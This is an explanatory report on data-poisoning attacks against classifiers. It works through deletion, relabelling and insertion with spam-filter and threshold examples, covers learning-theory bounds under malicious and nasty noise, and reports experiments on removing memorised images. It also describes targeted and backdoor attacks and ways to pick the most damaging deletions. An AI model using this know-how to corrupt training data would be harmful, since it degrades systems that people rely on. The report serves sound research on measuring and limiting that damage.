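# Deleted and corrupted training data: how far a classifier's accuracy can fall, and what limits the loss

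## What is trained, what is measured and what the adversary may change

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning system's training data to make the trained system worse. It differs from evasion, in which an attacker leaves the training alone and disguises the inputs to a trained system. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) uses older terms, calling manipulation of the training data a causative attack and exploitation of the trained classifier an exploratory attack. Most work on poisoning concerns false examples that an attacker adds, but an attacker can also do damage by removing true examples.

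### A small spam filter

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. A spam filter, for instance, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. A training algorithm picks the rule from a family of candidate rules using a training set of n labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of features x and a label y.

Take ten emails, so n = 10, and a single feature, the number of promotional words in the message. Five legitimate emails contain 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 such words, and five spam emails contain 4, 5, 8, 9 and 9. The candidate rules are thresholds: a message counts as spam if it has more than t promotional words. For each candidate rule h, the algorithm computes the share of mistakes on the training set,

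(1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and keeps the rule with the smallest share. This is empirical risk minimisation. Any threshold between 3 and 4 makes no mistakes on the ten emails; suppose the algorithm takes the middle of the gap, t = 3.5.

The error count is hard to minimise over richer families of rules because it changes in jumps. Practical algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, which is a convex or smooth penalty. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the sign of a score f(x) gives the class, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The substitution matters for security because one bad example can add at most 1/n to the share of mistakes, but its hinge or logistic loss grows without limit as the score moves further to the wrong side.

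Test accuracy is the share of new examples that the rule labels correctly. These examples come from the same source as the original training data, and the adversary cannot change them. Suppose 100 new emails arrive. Fifty are legitimate and contain at most three promotional words each. Of the fifty spam messages, ten contain four or five such words, five contain six, and the other 35 contain more than six. The filter with t = 3.5 labels all 100 emails correctly, so its test accuracy on them is 100%.

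### Deletion, insertion and alteration

If an adversary deletes the two spam emails with four and five promotional words, the gap between the classes runs from 3 to 8, so the algorithm puts the threshold at 5.5. Ten spam messages then get through, and test accuracy falls to 90%. The eight remaining training examples are unaltered and correctly labelled. The adversary's budget here is k = 2 examples, or a fraction η = k/n = 0.2 of the training set.

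Alteration changes the label or the features of an existing example. If the adversary relabels the same two emails as legitimate, the gap runs from 5 to 8, the threshold moves to 6.5 and accuracy falls to 85%. Insertion leaves the original ten emails in place, so the false examples have to outvote them. Two false "legitimate" emails with five promotional words each produce only a tie between the old threshold and the new one; a third settles it in the adversary's favour. (Those three make up 30% of the original set but 23% of the enlarged one. Either figure may appear as "the fraction poisoned", so it pays to check which.)

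An alteration is one deletion plus one insertion. To turn an example z into z′ is to pass from the training set D to

D′ = (D \ {z}) ∪ {z′},

which removes z and then adds z′. The training algorithm receives only D′, and D′ is the same by either route. It follows that k alterations equal k deletions together with k insertions. What differs from author to author is the price. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and so an alteration costs two. On that scale a guarantee against nine changes covers nine deletions but only four alterations.

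Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, charge one for an alteration. Their list of what an adversary might do has six cases, which also differ in how large the tampered training set can be:

| Permitted changes, to at most k examples | Size of the training set afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insert | n to n + k |
| Delete | n − k to n |
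| Alter | n |
| Insert or alter | n to n + k |
| Delete or alter | n − k to n |
| Insert, delete or alter | n − k to n + k |

The table has no separate row for insertion combined with deletion, because k insertions and k deletions produce the same training sets as k alterations. If each insertion and deletion counts separately, however, the adversary needs 2k changes instead of k. A defender who can rule out some of these kinds of change, for example because the data are stored in a log that nobody can erase, faces a weaker adversary, and Chen and colleagues derive stronger guarantees for that case.

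Standard definitions of data poisoning tend to leave out deletion. NIST, the US standards institute, describes poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as control of part of the training data through "inserting or modifying training samples". The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) writes the poisoned set as the clean set plus a set of poisoning samples, which leaves no way to represent a missing example. Learning theory's "nasty noise" model, a stricter relative of "malicious noise", does allow for removal, since the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. Attacks that only delete are sometimes called omission attacks.

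### Overall accuracy, single predictions and hidden triggers

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test distribution. NIST calls this an availability attack, since people switch off a filter that errs often enough. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter, in which the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence. Once those messages enter the training set labelled "spam", the ordinary words count against legitimate mail that contains them.

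A targeted attack tries to change a model's predictions on one or a few chosen test points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a lender's training data so that the model approves their own application. The paper also reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which relabelling two of the thousands of training images from "0" to "4" was enough to make the classifier label one test image of a 0 as a 4.

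In a hidden-trigger, or backdoor, attack, the adversary adds training examples that carry a distinctive pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and gives them a label of its choice. The trained classifier then handles ordinary inputs normally but assigns the chosen label to any input with the pattern. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of test inputs as well as training data. An adversary who can only delete examples cannot plant a pattern that no training example contains.

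The rest of this report covers the loss of overall accuracy and the changed prediction on a clean test point, and discusses hidden triggers only for comparison. Overall accuracy and single predictions need separate measures because overall accuracy is a poor guide to any single prediction. In a test set of 10,000 images, one changed prediction moves accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned data, points out that a model under targeted attack looks normal to anyone who monitors only aggregate accuracy. NIST notes that an indiscriminate attack usually does show up in aggregate accuracy.

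The share of test points that an adversary could flip one at a time, with a budget of k for each, is only an upper bound on the share that one attack with budget k can flip together. To lower accuracy, a single tampered training set has to produce many errors at once. Even if every test point has some pair of training examples whose removal changes its prediction, removing any one pair may do little harm overall, because each test point may depend on a different pair.

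The same division applies to the defences. Levine and Feizi contrast pointwise guarantees, which hold for a particular test input, with distributional guarantees, which ensure a level of average accuracy if the clean training data and the test data come from the same distribution. A distributional guarantee does not ensure that the model is right about any particular input, such as one person's loan application.

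### What the adversary knows

In the spam example, only one of the 45 possible pairs of emails moves the threshold to 5.5. An adversary who sees the ten emails and knows the midpoint rule can work out which pair it is, but one who knows neither has to guess.

Cinà and colleagues divide the adversary's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the model and the test points. Knowledge of the model includes the training algorithm, its settings and the initial values of the model's parameters. An adversary with full knowledge is "white-box", one with almost none is "black-box", and NIST uses "gray-box" for the wide range between them. Researchers adopt the white-box assumption, though it is often unrealistic, because a defence that withstands the best-informed adversary should withstand the others. Less informed adversaries can collect similar data, train a stand-in model and attack it,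 hoping the same changes will harm the real one. The adversary in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* knows only the family of candidate rules and can change only labels.

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) uses a similar scale for deletion attacks, from a "blind" adversary who does not know the training set, through one who knows it, to one who was able to put examples into it beforehand. The paper also distinguishes two limits on the adversary's budget: how many examples the adversary can remove, and which part of the training set they can choose them from. An adversary who can delete any ten examples in the training set can do more damage than one who must choose the ten from their own twelve records.

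The trained model also depends on chance. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and goes through its training examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. Two runs on the same data with different seeds give different models, which may disagree about a borderline test point. An adversary who knows the seed, along with everything else, can reproduce the victim's training run exactly in advance. An adversary who doesn't know the seed needs changes that do harm under most seeds. Because results vary with the seed, researchers who measure the harm have to average over several runs or remove the randomness. Levine and Feizi remove it by sorting the training examples and fixing the seed, so that the prediction depends only on the training set.

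### Retraining from scratch as the reference

A(D) is the classifier that the algorithm A produces from the training set D. The damage from an attack that changes D to D′ is the accuracy of A(D) minus the accuracy of A(D′), measured on the same clean test set. Each classifier comes from a complete training run, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Machine unlearning, a growing field, tries to avoid full retraining by adjusting the existing model until it resembles one trained without the deleted examples. Jasiorski and colleagues call the fully retrained model the "gold" model, the standard for judging such shortcuts.

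Their experiments show that a shortcut to full retraining can give a misleading measure of what deletion does. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, their network started at 95% accuracy. They deleted 5% of the training images at random and updated the model with a method based on Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the predictions are to each parameter. Accuracy dropped to 10%, the same as always guessing one class. After full retraining the loss was negligible, even with 30% of the images deleted, so nearly all of the collapse came from the updating method. The network was pre-trained, however, so its accuracy did not depend entirely on these images. A different shortcut gave anything from 16% to 94% accuracy on the same dataset, depending on its settings and on how much data they deleted.

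An adversary may also choose deletions one at a time, basing each choice on how the system responded to the last. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recalls an earlier concern that methods which approximate retraining with less computation may lose their guarantees in this setting. Such failures are a danger to whoever runs the system, but they are separate from how much a classifier depends on a few of its examples. Only retraining isolates that dependence.

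Defences should be measured the same way, because a filter that removes every poisoned example and half the good ones may still ruin the classifier. *SAGE* therefore also compares accuracy after cleaning with the accuracy that the original, untampered training set would have given.

### Who can delete, and who can only insert

An adversary needs some control over the data collection to delete examples from it. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, class deletion as an insider or supply-chain threat. In their example, one partner in a joint project to build a legal language model withholds every document about a particular statute, and the model handles questions about that statute badly. Similarly, an employee with write access to a database could delete a classifier's training examples, or a company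 that sells labelled data could leave some out.

People who withdraw their own records could also act as adversaries. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give individuals a right to have their data erased, and Jasiorski and colleagues point out that a model's owner may have to honour a request that makes the model worse. A coordinated group could choose its requests to cause such damage. It could also contribute the records first. Jasiorski and colleagues cite work in which an attacker plants a crafted example that does its harm only after unlearning. A faulty filter that discards unusual but correct examples leaves the same kind of gap in the data by accident, and a bound on the worst possible deletion covers this case too.

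Outsiders can mostly only add training examples, because they cannot reach those already in the collection. Goldblum and colleagues describe people who post corrupted material on the web for automated collectors to pick up, and others who send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. Outsiders often do not control the labels either. In an example from NIST, someone who submits a malicious program to a shared security database has to accept whatever label the antivirus tools give it. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, surveyed attacks on classifiers in daily use in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). The most common kind of poisoning in the survey was "model skewing", in which attackers feed in polluted training data to shift the classifier's boundary.

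## How much error deletion and alteration can force in theory

Deleting two emails lowered the ten-email spam filter's accuracy by ten percentage points, but those two emails were a fifth of its training set. In learning theory, the limit on the damage depends on the fraction of examples affected, η. For a learner that minimises its training errors and has plenty of examples, deleting a fraction η of them raises the test error to about η at most, and altering a fraction η raises it to about 2η at most. Both limits hold even if the adversary sees every example before choosing which ones to delete or alter.

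### A threshold on a line

In this example, 1,000 training points lie 0.001 apart, from 0.0005 to 0.9995. Points below 0.5 are labeled 0, and points above it are labeled 1. The candidate rules are again thresholds, and the test points are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so a learner that puts its threshold at 0.51 mislabels 1% of them. The adversary's budget is k = 10, or η = 1%.

Random deletion does almost nothing here. Only the two points on either side of 0.5 hold the threshold in place, and ten random deletions hit at least one of them with probability

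1 − (990 × 989)/(1000 × 999) ≈ 2%.

Even then, the gap usually widens by only one spacing. If a learner sets its threshold at the midpoint of the gap, the threshold moves by 0.0005 and accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points.

An adversary who can choose which ten points to delete removes those just above 0.5. The nearest remaining point with label 1 is then at 0.5105, so the midpoint moves to 0.505, and a learner that uses it loses half a percentage point of accuracy. But a learner could choose any threshold in the gap, since they all fit the remaining 990 points perfectly. The worst of them, just below 0.5105, lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

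Relabelling does more harm than deletion with the same budget. Suppose the adversary leaves the ten points between 0.50 and 0.51 alone and relabels the ten between 0.51 and 0.52 as 0. A threshold at 0.50 now makes ten training errors, all on the relabelled points. A threshold at 0.52 also makes ten, all on the correctly labelled points between 0.50 and 0.51. Any threshold that classifies the training points differently from these two makes more errors. Empirical risk minimisation could therefore choose either, and it loses 2% if it chooses 0.52. The adversary can avoid depending on how the tie is broken by shifting the relabelled block down by one point. A threshold of 0.519 then makes only nine errors, while 0.50 still makes ten, so the learner chooses 0.519 and loses 1.9%.

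Insertion alone can do about as much damage as deletion alone. Adding ten false points with the label 0 at 0.51 makes a threshold just above 0.51 fit the data as well as one at 0.50, so the learner can lose 1% in accuracy. An alteration combines a deletion with an insertion, and in this example their damage adds up.

The harm from a deletion also depends on where the data lie. If the classes are separated by an empty stretch from 0.4 to 0.6, with 500 points spread evenly on each side, deleting the ten nearest points with label 1 moves the midpoint from 0.5 to about 0.504. No test point lies between those two midpoints, so accuracy does not change. Relabelling still works, because the error count does not depend on distance. The adversary skips the ten points nearest the gap and relabels the next ten, which produces the same tie of ten errors against ten.

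### From thresholds to richer classes of rules

Thresholds are a very simple class. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single point either label, but given two points a < b, no threshold labels a as 1 and b as 0, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, and linear classifiers with p features have VC dimension p + 1.

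Suppose a class of rules has finite VC dimension d and contains the true rule, which labels every clean example correctly. An adversary tampers with a clean sample of n examples. Let h be the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the tampered set. The proof of both limits counts the errors h would make on the clean sample, which the learner never sees in full.

Under deletion, the true rule makes no errors on the remaining examples, so h makes none either. Any errors h makes on the clean sample are therefore on deleted examples. At most ηn examples are deleted, so h misclassifies at most a fraction η of the clean sample.

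Under alteration, the true rule can err only on the altered examples, so it makes at most ηn errors on the tampered set. Since h makes no more errors than the true rule there, it makes at most ηn on the untouched examples. It may also be wrong about every example as it stood before the adversary altered it, which adds at most another ηn:

errors of h on the clean sample ≤ ηn + ηn = 2ηn.

The remaining step goes from the clean sample to new test points. For a rule fixed in advance this would be the ordinary law of large numbers, but here the adversary influences which rule comes out. The guarantee has to hold for every rule in the class at once, and a finite VC dimension provides that. In the form that Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, uses, once n is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class has a test error of at most its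 error share on the clean sample plus ε. So

- after deletion of a fraction η, the test error is at most η + ε;
- after alteration of a fraction η, the test error is at most 2η + ε.

The sampling term ε can be larger than the error the adversary can force. With d = 1 and n = 1,000, the square root of d/n is about 3% before constants, while the adversary can force 1% or 2%. The example could ignore this term because its evenly spaced points are a better sample than a random draw would give. Allowing a factor slightly above 1 in front of η or 2η reduces the number of examples needed from order d/ε² to roughly d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

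The same counting argument applies when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule misclassifies a fraction β of the clean data, the limits become about β + η for deletion and β + 2η for alteration.

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Learning theorists usually state results of this kind for one of two standard adversaries. In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, the learner receives examples one at a time. Each example is uncorrupted with probability 1 − η. With probability η, the adversary supplies any example instead, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones.

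*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced a stronger adversary. It knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm, sees all n examples, and replaces whichever ones it chooses with examples of its own. The only restriction is that the number of replacements must follow the binomial distribution with parameters n and η, so it averages ηn. The alteration bound above is the 2η bound for nasty noise, apart from the small random variation in the number of replacements.

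For malicious noise, error-count minimisation does better. The training set contains about (1 − η)n honest examples, and the true rule errs at most on the other ηn. So h makes at most ηn errors in total. Even if all of them fall on honest examples, its error share among those is

ηn / ((1 − η)n) = η/(1 − η).

The honest examples remain a random sample, because coin tosses picked the adversary's positions independently of the examples' contents. The error share on them therefore carries over to test points, apart from the sampling term. Under nasty noise, the adversary chooses which examples to remove, so the rest are no longer a random sample. The learner may be wrong about every removed example, which accounts for the extra η.

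The formula also covers insertion into an existing training set. Adding ten false points to 1,000 clean ones gives η = 10/1010, so η/(1 − η) is exactly 1%, the same as the loss from insertion in the threshold example.

### One heavy point makes the bounds tight

No learner that gives each input a fixed label can improve on these figures in general. The proof needs only a class with two rules that agree on some input and disagree on another, x\*. The distribution puts substantial probability on x\*, which is therefore called a heavy point, and the rest where the two rules agree.

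For deletion, let x\* have probability just under η. The clean sample then contains slightly fewer than ηn copies of it, and the adversary deletes them all. The remaining data are the same under both rules, so any label the learner gives x\* is wrong under one of them, and the learner's error under that rule is about η.

For nasty noise, let x\* have probability 2η. The adversary flips the label of each copy of x\* in the sample independently with probability 1/2. The number of flips then follows the permitted binomial distribution exactly, and each copy is equally likely to carry either label, whichever rule is true. The learner must choose one label for x\* and risks an error of 2η.

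For malicious noise, the same argument works when x\* has probability η/(1 − η). Honest copies of x\* then make up a fraction (1 − η) × η/(1 − η) = η of the training set, and the adversary uses its fraction η to add as many copies with the wrong label. The learner again sees both labels equally often, and a wrong guess now adds η/(1 − η) to its error.

Error-count minimisation reaches all three figures as the data grow, so it is optimal among fixed rules, but getting close to the limit takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* considers a learner that aims for an error of ε under malicious noise. This is impossible at noise rates of ε/(1 + ε) or more, which is the same limit expressed as a noise rate. At a rate lower by Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. For a target error of 10%, the limit is a noise rate of about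 9.1%. At 8.1% the expression is about 1,000 + 100d, and at 9.0% it exceeds 100,000.

These worst cases over distributions rule out a better general bound for fixed rules, but the error on a particular dataset may be much smaller, as it was for the threshold with the empty stretch under deletion.

### Tossing a coin where the labels conflict

A learner can reduce the forced error by randomising. If it labels x\* by tossing a coin each time, it errs on half the occurrences of x\* under either rule, so the forced error is half as large. Blanc reports that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no randomised learner can achieve an error below ½·η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. They could approach that figure with a sample larger than the set of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reduced the error only to 6/7 of η/(1 − η).

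Blanc closed the gap with a learner whose error comes within ε of ½·η/(1 − η) for any class of finite VC dimension d, using on the order of d/ε² examples. The learner keeps a weighted collection of rules from the class and, in each round, turns their weighted vote at every input into a probability. This probability is more extreme than the vote share. Where two thirds of the weight favours a label, the learner predicts that label with probability at least 3/4. It then finds the rule in the class that would make the current predictions look worst if it were true, and shifts some weight towards that rule. After on the order of 1/ε rounds, no rule in the class makes the predictions look bad by more than ε. Each search is an ordinary error-minimisation problem, so anyone who can solve those can run the learner.

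Randomisation helps less against nasty noise when the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs. The best possible error is then 3η/2, and Blanc proves that even unlimited data cannot lower it. If the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, it can reduce its error to η, because it can check whether some kinds of input have become too common or too rare. A large sample of trustworthy unlabelled inputs serves the same purpose.

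| Adversary | Best fixed rule | Best randomised rule | The two at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½·η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of inputs known | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty noise restricted to labels | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

Among fixed rules, one method was optimal for every row of the table, but Blanc shows that no single randomised learner attains the best figure for both malicious noise and changed labels. Picking at random among rules in the class is also not enough. The malicious-noise learner mixes majority votes, each among up to seven rules.

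Blanc points out that a fixed classifier can match these gains from randomized predictions unless there are heavy points, meaning single inputs that are common. Without heavy points, one can make the random choice once for each input, record the results and use them as an ordinary classifier, because the effect of chance averages out over many inputs.

The relabelled threshold example shows the same thing without coins. If the true threshold were 0.52, an adversary could relabel the ten points between 0.50 and 0.51 as 1 and produce the same training set, so the data cannot distinguish a true threshold of 0.50 from one of 0.52. Error-count minimisation selects one of the two and risks a 2% loss. A threshold of 0.51 makes 20 training errors, twice as many, but loses only 1% in either case. The midpoint learner hedged against deletion in the same way, losing 0.5% where the worst consistent learner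 lost 1%. This kind of hedging is impossible with a heavy point because there is no intermediate choice.

### What the choice of points is worth

In the threshold example, a malicious adversary gets about ten random positions out of 1,000. Losing the honest examples in those positions does almost no harm, as random deletion showed, so the loss of about 1% comes from the examples the adversary inserts. A nasty adversary can also remove the honest examples that would have contradicted its false ones, which raises the loss to 2%. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the nasty adversary as able to both remove and add examples, and the malicious adversary as, roughly speaking, only able to add them.

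An adversary who can choose which points to corrupt therefore gains a factor of about two against a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors. But finding that rule can require searching an enormous class. Blanc, Huang and colleagues therefore ask how much the adversary gains against efficient learners, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

If the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, the choice is worth little more than before. Take an efficient learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues convert it into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about

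ε(1 − η) + η.

Removing examples amounts to changing the distribution of inputs. A learner that works for every distribution also works for the one that remains, which covers a share 1 − η of the original, but it can be wrong on the whole missing share η. If its error on the remaining distribution is ε, its total error can reach (1 − η)ε + η. The best error for fixed rules under malicious noise is ε = η/(1 − η), which makes the total η + η = 2η, the optimal figure for nasty noise.

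The argument does not hold for a learner designed for one fixed distribution, and the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The result assumes, as much of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

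In the construction, some of the inputs spell out a secret codeword, with each bit repeated many times. The labels of the other inputs look random to any fast algorithm that lacks a key, and the key depends on the codeword. A malicious adversary can attack a bit of the codeword only by adding examples with the opposite value. Both values then appear in the data, which reveals the tampering, so the learner treats that bit as missing. It uses an error-correcting code to narrow the codeword down to a short list, which it can test on the other examples. A nasty adversary can replace the honest copies, so the learner can't detect the tampering. The codewords contain few enough 1s that this adversary can turn every 1 into a 0, which makes all the codewords look the same.

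The class is artificial, and whether any natural class behaves like this is an open question. Still, the construction shows how removing examples can make falsification more harmful. A learner can treat contradictions in the data as a sign that some examples are false, but an adversary who removes the honest examples also removes the contradictions.

Many learners ignore such warnings. Blanc, Huang and colleagues say an algorithm "ignores contradictory examples" if its output stays the same when someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. For these algorithms, the gap shrinks to a factor of two even with a fixed distribution. If an efficient algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2 with almost the same error. The malicious adversary can cancel an honest example by adding a copy with the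 opposite label. To imitate one replacement by the nasty adversary, it therefore needs two additions, one to cancel the original and one to insert the new example. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on the factor of two.

Error-count minimisation belongs to this group, since a contradictory pair adds one error to every rule and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Hinge-loss minimisation in general does not, because the pair's combined loss grows once the score passes 1 in either direction. Outsiders usually cannot delete training points, but against a learner in this group they can get the same effect by adding points if they control the labels. In the threshold example, an outsider who adds ten points labelled 0 at the positions of the ten points just above 0.5 gives every threshold between 0.50 and 0.51 the same ten errors, which leaves the learner as undecided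 as if the ten honest points had been deleted.

### Seeing the sample before tampering

A separate question is how much an adversary gains from seeing the training examples if it can still make only the same kinds of change. An oblivious adversary alters the distribution before the sample is drawn from it, while an adaptive adversary alters the sample itself. With deletion, the oblivious adversary removes a region of probability η from the distribution, and the adaptive adversary removes ηn of the n examples drawn.

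Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, raised the general question of whether seeing the sample makes an adversary more powerful, and gave a simple case where it does. Suppose an algorithm receives the results of 10,000 coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. If the coin is fair, it says "yes" about once in a hundred tries, and an oblivious adversary who biases the coin slightly can barely change that rate. An adaptive adversary, who can count the heads first, can always force a "yes" by turning over at most 50 coins.

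They proposed collecting more data than the algorithm needs, say m examples instead of n, and training on n of them picked at random after the adversary has finished. In the coin example, the adversary can still fix the total number of heads among the m tosses, but the number in the random subset again varies by chance. They proved that this random selection works when the adversary can only add examples. They also showed that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, do not need it.

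Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every kind of change, including deletion. No test of the algorithm's output can tell the two adversaries apart with an advantage of more than ε, provided that m is of order

n⁴ (ln q)² / ε⁴.

Here q is the number of forms a single example can take after tampering, counting its original form. For deletion, q = 2, since an example either stays or disappears. Flipping labels in a two-class problem also gives q = 2. In both cases, the bound does not depend on how many different inputs exist. For arbitrary replacements, q is the number of possible examples, which is huge, but the bound depends on q only through its logarithm.

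The guarantee can require a very large sample. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the factor n⁴/ε⁴ is 10¹⁶. The true requirement may be far lower, but Blanc and Valiant show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable, even if the adversary can only delete examples. Their example is estimating how many of N possible values a uniform distribution uses. Up to logarithmic factors, √N examples are enough under oblivious deletion, but N are needed under adaptive deletion. In a small sample, the estimate depends on a few repeated values, and an adaptive adversary can see the repeats and delete them.

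Blanc and Valiant also conclude from their theorem that keeping a dataset private does not make it much more robust than making it public. But the oblivious adversary, who cannot see the dataset, still knows the distribution it was drawn from. An attacker who does not know the distribution or the true rule has much less information to use.

Training on a random subsample does not stop the attacks on the threshold. An oblivious adversary can remove the stretch from 0.50 to 0.51 from the distribution without seeing any examples, and every random subset of what remains will lack that stretch too. The adversary needs to know the population and the true rule to locate the boundary, but not the sample. Subsampling also does not improve the limits of η and 2η, which already hold for an adversary who sees everything. It is useful for algorithms whose behaviour depends on finer details of the sample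 and which have no known guarantee against adaptive tampering.

### Where the bounds stop applying

If deleting 1% of the training data lowers a classifier's accuracy by ten points, one of the theory's assumptions does not hold. One possibility is that the training set is too small. The theory requires a small sampling term, and by the general formula a linear classifier with 1,000 features needs far more than 1,000 examples to achieve this. With too few examples, rules that fit the training set about equally well may differ widely on new points, and a few deletions may determine which one the learner picks.

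Both limits also assume a learner that finds the rule with the fewest training errors, which is often impractical. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) cites strong evidence that with adversarial noise and arbitrary distributions the task is intractable even for linear classifiers. The counting argument does not carry over to the surrogate losses that practical learners use, because these losses don't cap the weight of a single false example.

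The limits also concern the average error over all test points. A classifier with 1% overall error can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If a training set of 1,000 examples has only ten of a rare kind of case, ten deletions can remove them all.

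## Accuracy after random and after chosen deletions

Image classifiers lose little accuracy when a random part of their training data is missing. A pre-trained network that Jasiorski and colleagues retrained without 30% of CIFAR-10 lost a negligible amount, but networks that learn only from the dataset lose more. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. These networks had an average accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on all the photographs. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, removing a random 32% lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points.

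### Why random deletion costs little at first

Experiments with smaller subsets show how the accuracy loss grows. *PruneFuse* (2026) and *SubZeroCore* (2025) each propose a way to pick a small training set that keeps accuracy high, and compare it with older methods. The table gives results for two of those older methods. The first picks the images a network is least confident about, and the second, Craig, looks for a subset that affects training much as the full set does.

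| Share of training images kept | CIFAR-10, least confident images (*PruneFuse*) | ImageNet, Craig (*SubZeroCore*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.5% | 51.4% |
| 20% | 87.7% | 59.3% |
| 30% | 90.9% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 93.0% | 66.3% |

With all of ImageNet, accuracy was 69.5%. Going from 10% to 20% of the images added 7.9 points, while going from 50% to 100% added 3.2. Random subsets would give somewhat different figures, but deleting a random 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, which also suggests that accuracy falls very little at first as images are removed.

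Some of the accuracy lost in such experiments may come from shorter training. A network trained for 200 passes over half the images makes half as many updates as one trained for 200 passes over all of them. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for picking training subsets, varies the share of data and the amount of training separately.

Accuracy barely falls at first under random deletion, mainly because the training data is redundant. Suppose a training set contains five similar photographs of a red bus from the front, and any one of them is enough for the network to recognise such buses. Randomly deleting 30% of the data removes all five with a probability of about 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, while deleting 90% removes all five with a probability of about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If there is only one such photograph, deleting 30% of the data removes it with a probability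 of 30%. Light random deletion therefore mostly removes examples that have substitutes, and the losses in accuracy come from the few that have none.

### Removing the examples a network memorises

An adversary would do better to delete the examples without substitutes. Feldman and Zhang looked for them by measuring how far a network memorises each training example. For an example (xᵢ, yᵢ), they define memorisation as

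mem(i) = P(i) − P₋ᵢ(i).

P(i) is the probability, over random seeds, that a network trained on the full training set gives xᵢ the label yᵢ, and P₋ᵢ(i) is the same probability after training without that example. If networks label an odd photograph of a bobsled correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't, its memorisation is the difference, 0.75. A typical photograph of a bobsled scores close to 0, because the network gets it right either way.

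Measuring this value directly for every example would take far too much computation. Estimating it for one example to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs without that example, so 50,000 examples would need about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data. For each example, they took the difference in how often networks trained with it and networks trained without it labelled it correctly, so every training run contributes to the estimate for every example.

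They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 include a given photograph and 600 do not. The typical error of an estimate is then at most about

√(1/600 + 1/1400) ≈ 0.05.

The estimator differs slightly from the definition in that it averages over training sets 70% of the full size. A photograph with one close companion gets a higher score than it would under the exact definition, because the companion is missing from about 30% of the subsets.

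Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet photographs with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, about 32% of the total (some 410,000), and retrained the network. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number of random photographs. Choosing by memorisation therefore increased the loss by about a third, a modest difference for so large a deletion. But memorisation measures how much an example affects the network's answer on that same example, whereas an adversary wants to change answers on test data.

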